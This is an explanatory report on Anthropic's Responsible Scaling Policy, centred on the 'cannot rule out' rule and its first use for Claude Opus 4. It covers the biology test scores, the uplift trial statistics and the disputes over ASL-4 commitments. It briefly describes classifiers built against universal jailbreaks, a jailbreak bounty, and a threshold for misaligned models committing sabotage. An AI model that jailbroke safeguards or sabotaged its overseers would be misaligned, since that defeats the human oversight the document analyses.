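# Objections to Anthropic's "cannot rule out" standard for assigning safety levels to Claude models

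## How Anthropic decides which protections a model needs

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy in which Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks from those models. Anthropic first published it in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The basic idea, that models need stronger protections as they become able to do more dangerous things, has stayed much the same. Anthropic therefore has to decide what each model can do, but tests often don't settle this. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had a particular dangerous ability, although it had not found that the model did. Outside analysts have objected to this "cannot rule out" standard on several grounds.

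### Thresholds and standards

In the policy, a capability threshold describes something a model can do, and a standard describes what Anthropic must do once a model can do it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, includes a threshold called CBRN-3. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. In principle, a model either has this ability or doesn't, whatever Anthropic does. The matching standard, ASL-3, lists requirements the company must meet.

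An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered tier of protections. Each tier includes deployment protections against misuse by the model's users and security protections against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who holds them run it. At ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs automated checks for misuse, and keeps security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. At ASL-3, the safeguards have to hold up against people who keep trying to get around them, and the weights have to be safe from criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and the less targeted kinds of state hacking. ASL-3 does not cover attacks by a state that targets Anthropic in particular. Even so, the company expected this level of security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

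Thresholds and standards do not correspond one to one. AI R&D-4, another threshold in version 2.2, describes a model that can do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. A model that reached it would need only the security half of ASL-3, along with a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. A standard can also cover a model that has reached no threshold, since Anthropic is free to protect a model more heavily than its abilities require. A reader who knows only that a model has ASL-3 protections can therefore infer little about the model itself.

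### One determination from start to finish

A determination is Anthropic's formal decision on whether a model has reached a threshold. Version 2.2 contains the most detailed procedure for making one.

Anthropic first does a quick check on whether the new model is notably more capable than the last one to go through full testing. The model qualifies if its performance has improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or if six months have passed, since better ways of fine-tuning and prompting models will have accumulated in that time. Effective compute is a measure that includes better algorithms as well as more computation. If neither condition is met, Anthropic does not have to test further, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, can still order a full assessment.

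In the full assessment, Anthropic must show that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold, even after the kinds of improvement a moderately resourced outsider could make. Staff map out who might do harm and how, then run tests meant to give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. They also try hard to draw those skills out, using versions of the model without refusal training, because a thief or a determined user might get past the refusals. They informally forecast how far the scores will rise before the next round of testing. The assessment should ideally take about a month.

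Anthropic intends the tests to trigger before a model has the dangerous ability. A low score is therefore reassuring, but a high score mostly means that Anthropic can't use the test to rule the ability out, and doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

Staff then write a Capability Report. To keep a model at ASL-2, the report has to make a positive case that the model is far enough from the threshold, because failing to find danger is not enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and make the final decision together. They also collect comments from colleagues and outside experts, usually to improve the methods for next time, though in high-stakes cases they will probably ask before deciding.

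If the two officers decide to release the model, they must first send their decision, the report and the feedback to Anthropic's board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Version 2.2 gives neither body a vote on the determination. Changes to the RSP itself do require the board's approval. The same two officers propose them, and the board consults the Trust before approving them. Where the policy's wording is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive until the next update.

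If Anthropic cannot show that ASL-2 safeguards are enough, it moves the model to ASL-3 safeguards and runs a further assessment to confirm that ASL-4 is unnecessary. The same two officers receive a second document, the Safeguards Report, and decide whether the protections are good enough. If the ASL-3 measures are not ready in time, the officers can approve stopgaps that give the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. Anthropic publishes a summary of all this, normally in the system card, the report of test results and determinations that it releases with a model.

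### Ruled out, ruled in, or neither

The evidence from such an assessment can support three different findings.

- **Ruled out.** The evidence shows that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold.
- **Ruled in.** The evidence shows that the model has reached it.
- **Neither.** The evidence is too weak, or too mixed, to show either.

Suppose a model does well on written questions about growing a pathogen, but nobody has measured whether it helps a novice in a real laboratory. The good answers make it hard to rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, but they don't show that it has, because answering questions is different from getting a beginner through months of laboratory work. Whether the model has crossed the threshold stays uncertain until someone produces better evidence.

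Under version 2.2, these three findings lead to only two courses of action. If Anthropic has ruled out that a model has reached the threshold, the model keeps its current protections. In the other two cases it gets stronger ones, because the policy treats a failure to rule a threshold out as if the model had crossed it. When Anthropic applies a safety level because it cannot rule the threshold out, the designation is precautionary, meaning that Anthropic has not found that the model reached the threshold. If a company announced only the level, readers could not tell whether it had made that finding.

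Distinguishing the first finding from the third also takes some judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like.

### How the policy changed

The original RSP took effect on 19 September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance institute GovAI, the policy defined capability levels and the protections each would need, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. At that stage "ASL" referred to both models and safeguards, and Anthropic tied its thresholds to tests it specified in advance.

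Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, separated the two meanings by defining an ASL as a set of safeguards and making capability thresholds a separate concept. Anthropic also replaced the prespecified tests with the positive case described above. It said that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The interval between full assessments grew from three months to six. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that it had finished one round of testing three days late under the old rule, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

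Anthropic made two smaller updates in 2025. Version 2.1, of 31 March, added a higher weapons threshold for models that could substantially help state programmes, and split the AI research threshold in two. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security covers.

The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to doing the latter on its own. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Critics have viewed the change less favorably, but the new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three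 to six months. Each report assesses catastrophic risk across all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, and explains whether the company believes it has crossed any threshold. Anthropic published the first in February 2026.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. They now tell the board and the Trust promptly after approving a Risk Report, whereas under version 2.2 they shared a deployment decision before acting on it. The board and the Trust must both approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the same risk.

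Anthropic then updated the policy four times. Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified the threshold for automated research. Version 3.2 (29 April) let the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 (26 May) rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, revised the automated-research threshold again and allowed a Risk Report to describe the company's position as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applies Version 3.4 and opens by describing the changes to both thresholds.

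### The thresholds in 2026

Version 3.4 of the policy has four thresholds. The two for weapons are called CB-1 and CB-2 for short, although the policy spells them out.

| Threshold | What it describes | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | A model can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons and use them | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
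| Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | A model can stand in for the scarce experts whose skills are now the main barrier to new weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and propose ways to detect such threats early |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A model has enough access, trust and autonomy that it could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | Describe the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the remaining risk in Risk Reports |
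| Automated research | AI could replace Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse internal AI development, and test models for harmful tendencies |

CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3 but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. For CB-2, Anthropic imagines a well-funded team, with perhaps millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes, that wants to design, test, produce and spread a new agent. Without modern AI, the team would have to recruit one of the world's leading specialists, a group that Anthropic estimates to be in the hundreds. A model reaches CB-2 if the team could use it in place of that specialist, for weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so later improvements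 in freely available AI don't change the threshold.

Unlike the other thresholds, the misalignment threshold depends partly on how people use a model. The same model might meet it inside a company that relies on AI to train and check the next generation of models, but not in a customer's office.

Anthropic still uses ASL terms, in a reduced role, to describe the protections it has in place today, and the table shows ASL-3 as the minimum for both weapons thresholds. For future models, the company has dropped numbered lists of controls because it considers them too rigid. It prefers to describe the argument that a developer should be able to make, so version 3.4 has no ASL-4. The policy also no longer includes the sentence that treated a model as having crossed a threshold if Anthropic tried and failed to rule that out.

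### What outsiders ask

Outside analysts ask three things about these decisions.

**Can anyone show a designation to be wrong?** METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed two of Anthropic's findings on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* traces the February 2026 finding mainly to a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

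The two officers who make the determinations also propose changes to the thresholds. A determination does not have to rest on tests of an existing model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a procedure for moving a model up a safety level when the evidence is unclear, but no separate procedure for moving it back down when the evidence improves.

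## The rule that doubt counts as crossing, and its first use

If Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold, version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires it to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic first raised a model's protections on these grounds in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

### What the rule commits Anthropic to

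Under the "as though" wording, Anthropic must apply ASL-3 protections and also check that ASL-4 is unnecessary, but it does not have to conclude anything about the model itself.

Anthropic can fail to make its case for reasons that have little to do with the model. It must argue that it has examined every threat that carries substantial risk. It must also explain its test results and check that the scores reflect the model's abilities and not a flaw in the test. A weak model that Anthropic had tested badly would therefore get the stronger protections too. In a footnote, Anthropic warns that for a long time it may be unable to rule out the risk to its satisfaction, even though its models are not demonstrably close to a threshold.

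Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained this caution to TIME by comparing death tolls. He reckoned that most other things a terrorist could do might kill ten or a hundred people, whereas COVID had killed millions (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Protecting a harmless model too heavily wastes some computing power and blocks some legitimate questions. It makes sense to accept many mistakes of that kind if protecting a dangerous model too lightly could help someone start a pandemic.

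### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic decided to use ASL-3 before it had finished testing the model. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had stayed at ASL-2 but done somewhat better than earlier models on tasks related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if nobody had yet determined that it needed them. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice with them.

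The Frontier Red Team then tested several versions of Claude Opus 4 from different points in training, some of them without refusal training, and wrote a report. Anthropic explained in the system card that the report gave the best score any version had reached, so that an ability seen in an earlier version would not be missed if the final version did worse. A separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, criticised the report.

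The table gives the main automated tests for CBRN-3, the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons. Claude Sonnet 4 is a less capable model that Anthropic released on the same day.

| Test | The mark Anthropic set | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
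| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the average expert score | Above the mark | Above the mark |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | As good as experts on at least 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing viral DNA that gets past the screening at companies that make DNA | One complete design that works and evades several screening methods | None | None |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Close to human level |

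These results were mixed. Claude Opus 4 scored above the upper mark on one virology task and between the two marks on the other, but did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions. Anthropic considered the weapons questions unreliable because people grade the answers by hand. It also no longer learned much from the virology questions with images, because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on them.

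Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte also spent three days questioning Claude Opus 4. They found substantially more risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. In a separate trial, participants who had the model wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as plans written without it. Several outside testers told Anthropic that the model was different in kind from any they had tested before.

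Nearly all the published evidence is about biology, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration handles the nuclear and radiological tests. It gives Anthropic only general findings, which the company doesn't publish.

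Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. It said it had not determined that the model had done so, and called the use of ASL-3 "precautionary" and "provisional". Kaplan told TIME, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". But in the same interview he said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to make something like COVID with the model's help. A reader could easily take that for a finding that the model was dangerous.

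Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 even though both of its virology scores fell between 50% and 80%, a range that Anthropic had said would require further evaluation. Anthropic wrote only that the model remained below the threshold for ruling the ability in, which does not rule it out. It did have other evidence for the decision. The Deloitte specialists rated Sonnet 4 about level with Sonnet 3.7, and it helped people less in the planning trial. Anthropic assigned Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 different levels by judging the evidence as a whole, since no single score could have settled the matter.

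### The protections that followed

The main new barrier for users was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check prompts and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic's staff defined forbidden, acceptable and borderline uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. The new safeguards blocked every harmful answer when the company reran biology prompts from its ordinary safety tests.

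Anthropic aimed the classifiers at universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its safeguards. The experts it consulted thought that most of the danger lay in repeated help with long projects, so it did not try to block isolated facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also uses slower monitoring systems to detect what the classifiers miss, and runs a bounty programme that pays people who report universal jailbreaks. By the release, the programme had turned up one, which Anthropic fixed, and Perrigo reported that the finder received $25,000. Organisations that Anthropic has vetted can get exemptions for legitimate research.

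Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and staff computers run only software on an approved list. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives the company a chance to notice.

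Anthropic expected its first attempt at ASL-3 to have faults, and the classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. The company still judged that the measures met the ASL-3 standard.

### Ruling out the next level

Under version 2.2, Anthropic also had to confirm that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. For weapons, this meant ruling out CBRN-4, the ability to give substantial help to a state weapons programme that already has expert teams. The company relied on three kinds of evidence.

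- **Creative biology questions.** SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41, a difference within the margin of error. There was no agreed pass mark, and SecureBio's researchers guessed that human experts would score only about 0.10.
- **Computational biology tasks.** On four of six tasks, every model fell clearly below the mark for ruling the ability out. On one of the others, half of the Claude 4 models' answers beat that mark. Anthropic found that the models could sometimes do well by looking up or remembering published results, which was not the skill it wanted to measure.
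- **An expert's assessment.** One specialist spent two days discussing weapon design with the model. The specialist found that it gave some help in at least one place, but was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic treated the creative biology result as weak evidence and warned that gradual change can hide the crossing of an important threshold. That warning also applies to the expert's assessment. Showing that a new model is about as good as the last one is reassuring only if the last one was far from the threshold. Successive small improvements could also add up to a crossing that no single comparison would reveal.

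For AI research, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 could do the job of a junior researcher. The model scored 0.355 on a set of research tasks, below Sonnet 3.7's 0.440, though Anthropic suspected that part of the gap came from prompts tuned for the older model. All the researchers Anthropic surveyed agreed that Claude Opus 4 could not do the job. This survey evidence is more direct than the biology evidence, because the researchers knew the work and had used the model.

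Anthropic had a practical reason to want a clear answer on CBRN-4. The rule about doubt applies at every level, so if the company had been unable to rule CBRN-4 out, it would have had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 protections, but it had not yet specified them and only planned to add details later. With no standard to apply, it would probably have had to hold the model back.

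### An obligation or a choice

In announcing the decision, Anthropic described its policy in two ways. It first wrote that the policy requires stronger protections if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below one. It later wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" and to use a higher standard than it is sure the model needs. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below CBRN-3, so by the first description it had to use ASL-3, while by the second it was being more careful than required. The same ambiguity appears in the policy, where the main text says Anthropic "will" apply the protections, but the footnote about long periods of doubt says it expects to "choose to implement" them.

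If the designation was an obligation, releasing the model at ASL-2 would have broken the policy. The new safeguards would have had to meet the whole ASL-3 standard from the first day, and if they fell short, Anthropic would have had to find equally good stopgaps or withdraw the model. It would also have had to pause the training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place. Outsiders could check compliance by asking to see the case that a model is far below the threshold, and if Anthropic had none, the protections would have to be in place.

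This reading also makes it puzzling that Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 required the ASL-3 standard. If doubt is enough to make the standard compulsory, Claude Opus 4 already required it, and the open question was whether the model had the dangerous ability.

If the designation was a choice, Anthropic did not owe anyone evidence for it. It could apply ASL-3 to practise or to reassure the public, and it could release another model with identical scores at ASL-2. Outsiders would learn from the safety level how cautious the company felt, but almost nothing about the model. Because the rules did not require the extra protection, an imperfect first attempt would matter less, and Anthropic would deserve more credit for taking on the burden.

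The order of events removes part of the conflict. When Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 for its next model, it had not finished testing that model, so no rule required this. The policy allowed Anthropic to release a model only if it had shown that the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had put ASL-3 in place and ruled out the need for anything stronger. By the time of the release, the tests had left Anthropic unsure whether the model met the first condition. It could have delayed the release and kept testing, but once it decided to go ahead in May, the policy's wording required ASL-3.

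The obligation still depends on the company's judgement, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case for a lower level is good enough. They decided that it was for Claude Sonnet 4, despite the model's middling virology scores. An outsider who disagreed could not point to any score at which the policy would have required a higher level.

### Whether "treated as" triggers promises about "reached"

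The status of Claude Opus 4 also mattered because Anthropic had promised, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". That policy described only the first levels. On the day of the model's release, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic had reached ASL-3, because it was treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model, and that its latest policy had no public definition of ASL-4.

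An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that the company could change its commitments whenever it liked, since the board of directors has to approve changes. Anthropic had recorded the removal of the promise in a marked-up PDF linked from the policy's version history, but the main page did not mention it. Lovely added this to the article after publication, but still asked what a commitment is worth if a company can withdraw it with so little public notice.

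Evan Hubinger, who heads Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic and posts in a personal capacity, objected to a forum post that had repeated the charge. "This is false," he wrote, saying that the policy clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 for both before releasing it. The post's author apologised and withdrew it.

Lovely replied that the thresholds did exist, but that Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define the ASL-4 evaluations, including early-warning tests, before it trained ASL-3 models. Lovely also pointed out that the AI R&D-4 threshold, despite its name, requires ASL-3 security, while AI R&D-5 is the one that requires ASL-4. An Anthropic employee agreed that the terminology was confusing but maintained that the company had not dropped ASL-4.

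Hubinger was right that Anthropic had written thresholds above CBRN-3 and tested for them, but Lovely was also right that the policy contained neither the promised warning tests nor a description of ASL-4 protections for weapons risks. The system card partly makes up for the missing warning tests, because it describes the tests Anthropic used to rule out ASL-4. But it came out with the finished model, and one of those tests had no pass mark. The missing description of protections was more serious, since Anthropic would have needed those protections immediately if the tests had not ruled out ASL-4.

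A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted Anthropic's statement that it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold. The reader asked how the company distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had, and whether any such difference meant that Anthropic had technically kept its promise.

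On a literal reading, Anthropic had kept its promise. The promise fell due when the company reached ASL-3. In 2023 that term described the model as well as its safeguards, and Anthropic had not found that Claude Opus 4 fitted the description. The 2025 rule does not clearly change this. Under it, Anthropic will act "as though" the model has crossed the threshold, but the company explains that this means taking two particular steps, and keeping older promises is not one of them.

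The purpose of the promise suggests the opposite answer. A company defines the next level early so that the definition is ready when a model might need it, and a model that may already have crossed one threshold could be approaching another. The literal reading would also give Anthropic an incentive to leave the question open, because if it applied the protections but never settled whether the model had crossed the threshold, it would never have to keep any promise that depends on reaching it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic held back a finding on Claude Opus 4 for this reason, but its footnote allows for a long period of doubt.

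Anthropic can avoid the problem by tying a promise to its own actions. Version 2.2 has one such promise. When the company upgrades a model's protections, it must also add to the policy any further thresholds for which those protections would be too weak. This duty applied in May 2025 whether or not Claude Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, and Anthropic had added CBRN-4 to the policy two months earlier. The old promise to define the next level's evaluations was not tied to an action in this way, and Anthropic had withdrawn it by May 2025.

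### How prediction markets settled the question

The same ambiguity caused trouble on Manifold, a website where people bet, mostly with play money, on questions about the future. The person who creates a question usually judges its outcome, so several people who had written questions about the first ASL-3 model had to decide whether Anthropic's announcement counted.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, created the Manifold market *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, which resolved to yes on 23 May. One trader objected that the question was about a model's abilities, whereas Anthropic had announced only safety measures. Mowshowitz answered that a model is ASL-3 if the company has to deploy ASL-3 precautions for it. He took for granted that Anthropic had to, which is the obligation reading of the policy. His answer also treats a model that nobody can show to be safe the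 same as a dangerous one.

The market *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required an announcement "without hedging". Its creator was about to resolve it to yes when a trader pointed out that Anthropic had not said the model was ASL-3. The creator then decided to wait until Anthropic made a final determination.

A third creator ran two markets and at first treated the announcement differently in each. Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* required a public disclosure from a credible research institution, followed by a six-month wait. The creator counted the Claude Opus 4 announcement provisionally and would stop counting it if Anthropic later decided that ASL-2 was enough. Anthropic did not do so within the six months, and the market resolved on 24 November 2025 to "Other", the option for dates later than those listed.

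The same person's other market, *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, asked whether the first such model would qualify because of misuse or because of its autonomy. The market could settle only if Anthropic clearly disclosed that it had found a model to qualify. The creator doubted that the May announcement was clear enough and left the market open. At one point, traders put the chance that the answer would be misuse at 90%. On 24 November, the day Claude Opus 4.5 came out, the creator proposed to settle the market on that model instead, as a case of misuse, unless someone objected within a day. The evidence was a line in the new system card saying Anthropic had determined that ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate. That line is also about the safeguards, and Anthropic could have written it without finding that the model had crossed the threshold.

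## Whether any test result could show a designation to be wrong

The people who had to settle those bets disagreed about what Anthropic had claimed. Anthropic had said only that it could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. It is hard to say what test result, if any, would prove such a claim wrong.

### Three claims and the evidence against each

Anthropic could claim that a model has crossed a threshold, that the model is far below it, or that nobody can yet tell. Different evidence would count against each claim.

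Anthropic's claim that a model had crossed CBRN-3 would be wrong if people with basic training did hardly any better at making a weapon with the model than without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so the evidence has to come from harmless work that needs similar skills. A large trial in which the model barely helped novices in a real laboratory would count heavily against the claim.

If Anthropic said a model was far below the threshold, the same trial could refute that claim by showing a large benefit. A high score on a written test would only remove one of Anthropic's reasons for thinking the model safe.

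A "cannot rule out" designation is a claim about the evidence, so a fact about the model can't refute it directly. The claim is false if the existing evidence already settles the question and Anthropic has misread it. Better evidence can later resolve the uncertainty and make the claim out of date, but that doesn't show the claim was wrong when Anthropic made it. Anthropic could have been right to be unsure in May 2025 even if a later trial showed that Claude Opus 4 had been harmless all along.

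Whether Anthropic can rule out the need for a higher safety level also depends on how thoroughly it tests the model. A company that ran only weak tests could truthfully say, for as long as it liked, that it could not rule this out.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes tests meant to rule out an ability from tests meant to show that a model has it. The second kind is harder to run and usually needs human participants. Anthropic focused on the first kind, so its tests were unlikely to establish that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold.

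### Yellow lines and red lines

Anthropic's staff have sometimes called the capability threshold a "red line". They deliberately set a lower "yellow line", the test score past which they can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold.

The gap between the lines allows for errors in testing. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and better prompting may improve its performance after the test. In 2024 a member of Anthropic's staff acknowledged that one round of testing had drawn out significantly less than the models could do. The company had still thought it unlikely that the models had crossed a threshold, because their scores were so far below it. Poor testing can therefore support a firm conclusion about a weak model, but not about one near the line.

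People outside the company have confused the two lines. The 2023 policy appeared to define early signs that a model could replicate itself as 50% success on a set of tasks. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus, it treated 50% on a set of five tasks as a yellow line. A critic accused the company of relabelling a threshold as a mere warning, then apologised after another reader pointed out that the policy had offered its tasks only as placeholders.

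On the two virology tasks Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4, a score below 50% would rule the ability out, so reaching that mark is a warning. A score above 80% would rule it in, though not conclusively, because the threshold describes what people could do with the model's help, and a computer test doesn't measure that directly. Anthropic was estimating the score at which that ability would show up.

### Whether the existing evidence settled the matter

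A critic could have argued that Anthropic misread its evidence about Claude Opus 4 in either direction. The model scored 83% on one of the virology tasks, above the threshold for ruling the ability in, which at face value suggests that it is dangerous. But in the weapons-planning trial, it improved people's plans by less than Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk, which suggests that the danger is tolerable.

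The virology score is weaker than it looks because it is the best of five attempts. On a different test, of creative biology, Anthropic preferred the average to the best attempt because an attacker would not know which answer was right. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on that test but reached 0.81 when Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Counting the best attempt helps avoid missing a danger, but it is a poor basis for declaring that a novice could use the model to make a virus.

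The planning trial deserves more attention because it measured what people could do with the model. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven leading AI companies, Anthropic, with such a trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

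| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, which is under the lower limit. Anthropic wrote that this was too close to rule the threshold out, but it didn't say how far below 2.8 a model would have to be to rule it out.

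### How much the trial could show

Whether 2.53 is too close depends on its precision, and so on what "± 13" means. Anthropic doesn't explain the symbol in its chapter on weapons tests. It often means a 95% margin of error, a range wide enough to contain the true average in about 95 of 100 repeated trials.

On that reading, the margin of 13 points is 52% of the internet-only score but only 21% of the Opus 4 score, so most of the uncertainty in their ratio comes from the group without the model. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of 0.52² + 0.21², or about 0.56, on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal ratios. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power 0.56 converts this to a factor of 1.75. The ratio of the rounded scores is 63 ÷ 25, or 2.52, and dividing and multiplying it by 1.75 gives a range from about 1.4 to 4.4.

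Anthropic's limit of 2.8 is well inside that range. The data are consistent with a model that helps only a little and with one that helps far more than Anthropic considered acceptable, so the trial did not clear Claude Opus 4.

A larger trial would narrow the range. On the logarithmic scale, 2.52 is only about 0.105 below 2.8, so to exclude 2.8 the combined margin would have to shrink from 0.56 to 0.105, a factor of 5.3. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of participants, so the trial would need about 5.3², or 28, times as many people, roughly 220 to 280 in each group instead of 8 to 10. Even then, if the true ratio were 2.52, about half of such trials would measure a higher ratio by chance and fail to exclude 2.8.

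For Claude Sonnet 4, the rounded scores give a ratio of 1.68, with a range from about 0.9 to 3.0. This range also barely includes Anthropic's mark of 2.8, and about 1.3 times as many participants would have been enough to exclude it. A one-sided test would put the upper limit at about 2.7, just below the mark, but other standard formulas put it above 2.8.

The result changes if Anthropic meant something else by the symbol. It might have meant the standard deviation, which measures how much individual participants' scores varied, or the standard error, which is the typical error in a group's average and about half the 95% margin. The table repeats the calculation for each reading. The calculation for the standard deviation assumes nine people per group.

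| Meaning of "±" | Range for Opus 4 | Range for Sonnet 4 | Participants needed to exclude 2.8 for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% margin of error | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 | 28 times as many |
| Standard deviation | 1.7 to 3.6 | 1.1 to 2.5 | 12 times as many |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.5 | 0.5 to 5.3 | 108 times as many |

These ranges are approximate, since the groups were small and percentage scores can't spread evenly in both directions. But the trial doesn't clear Claude Opus 4 under any reading of the symbol, and it clears Claude Sonnet 4 only if the symbol means the standard deviation.

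The trial gives better support for ranking the two models. On the 95% reading, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 21 points higher than people with Claude Sonnet 4, with a margin of about 17, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. This comparison doesn't depend on the uncertain internet-only score. However, Anthropic tested an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one, which would exaggerate the difference.

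The trial may also have been unable to show that a model had crossed the threshold. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define the term. A model could reach that threshold if it means an average score of 80%, but not if it means a gain of 80 percentage points over a baseline of 25%.

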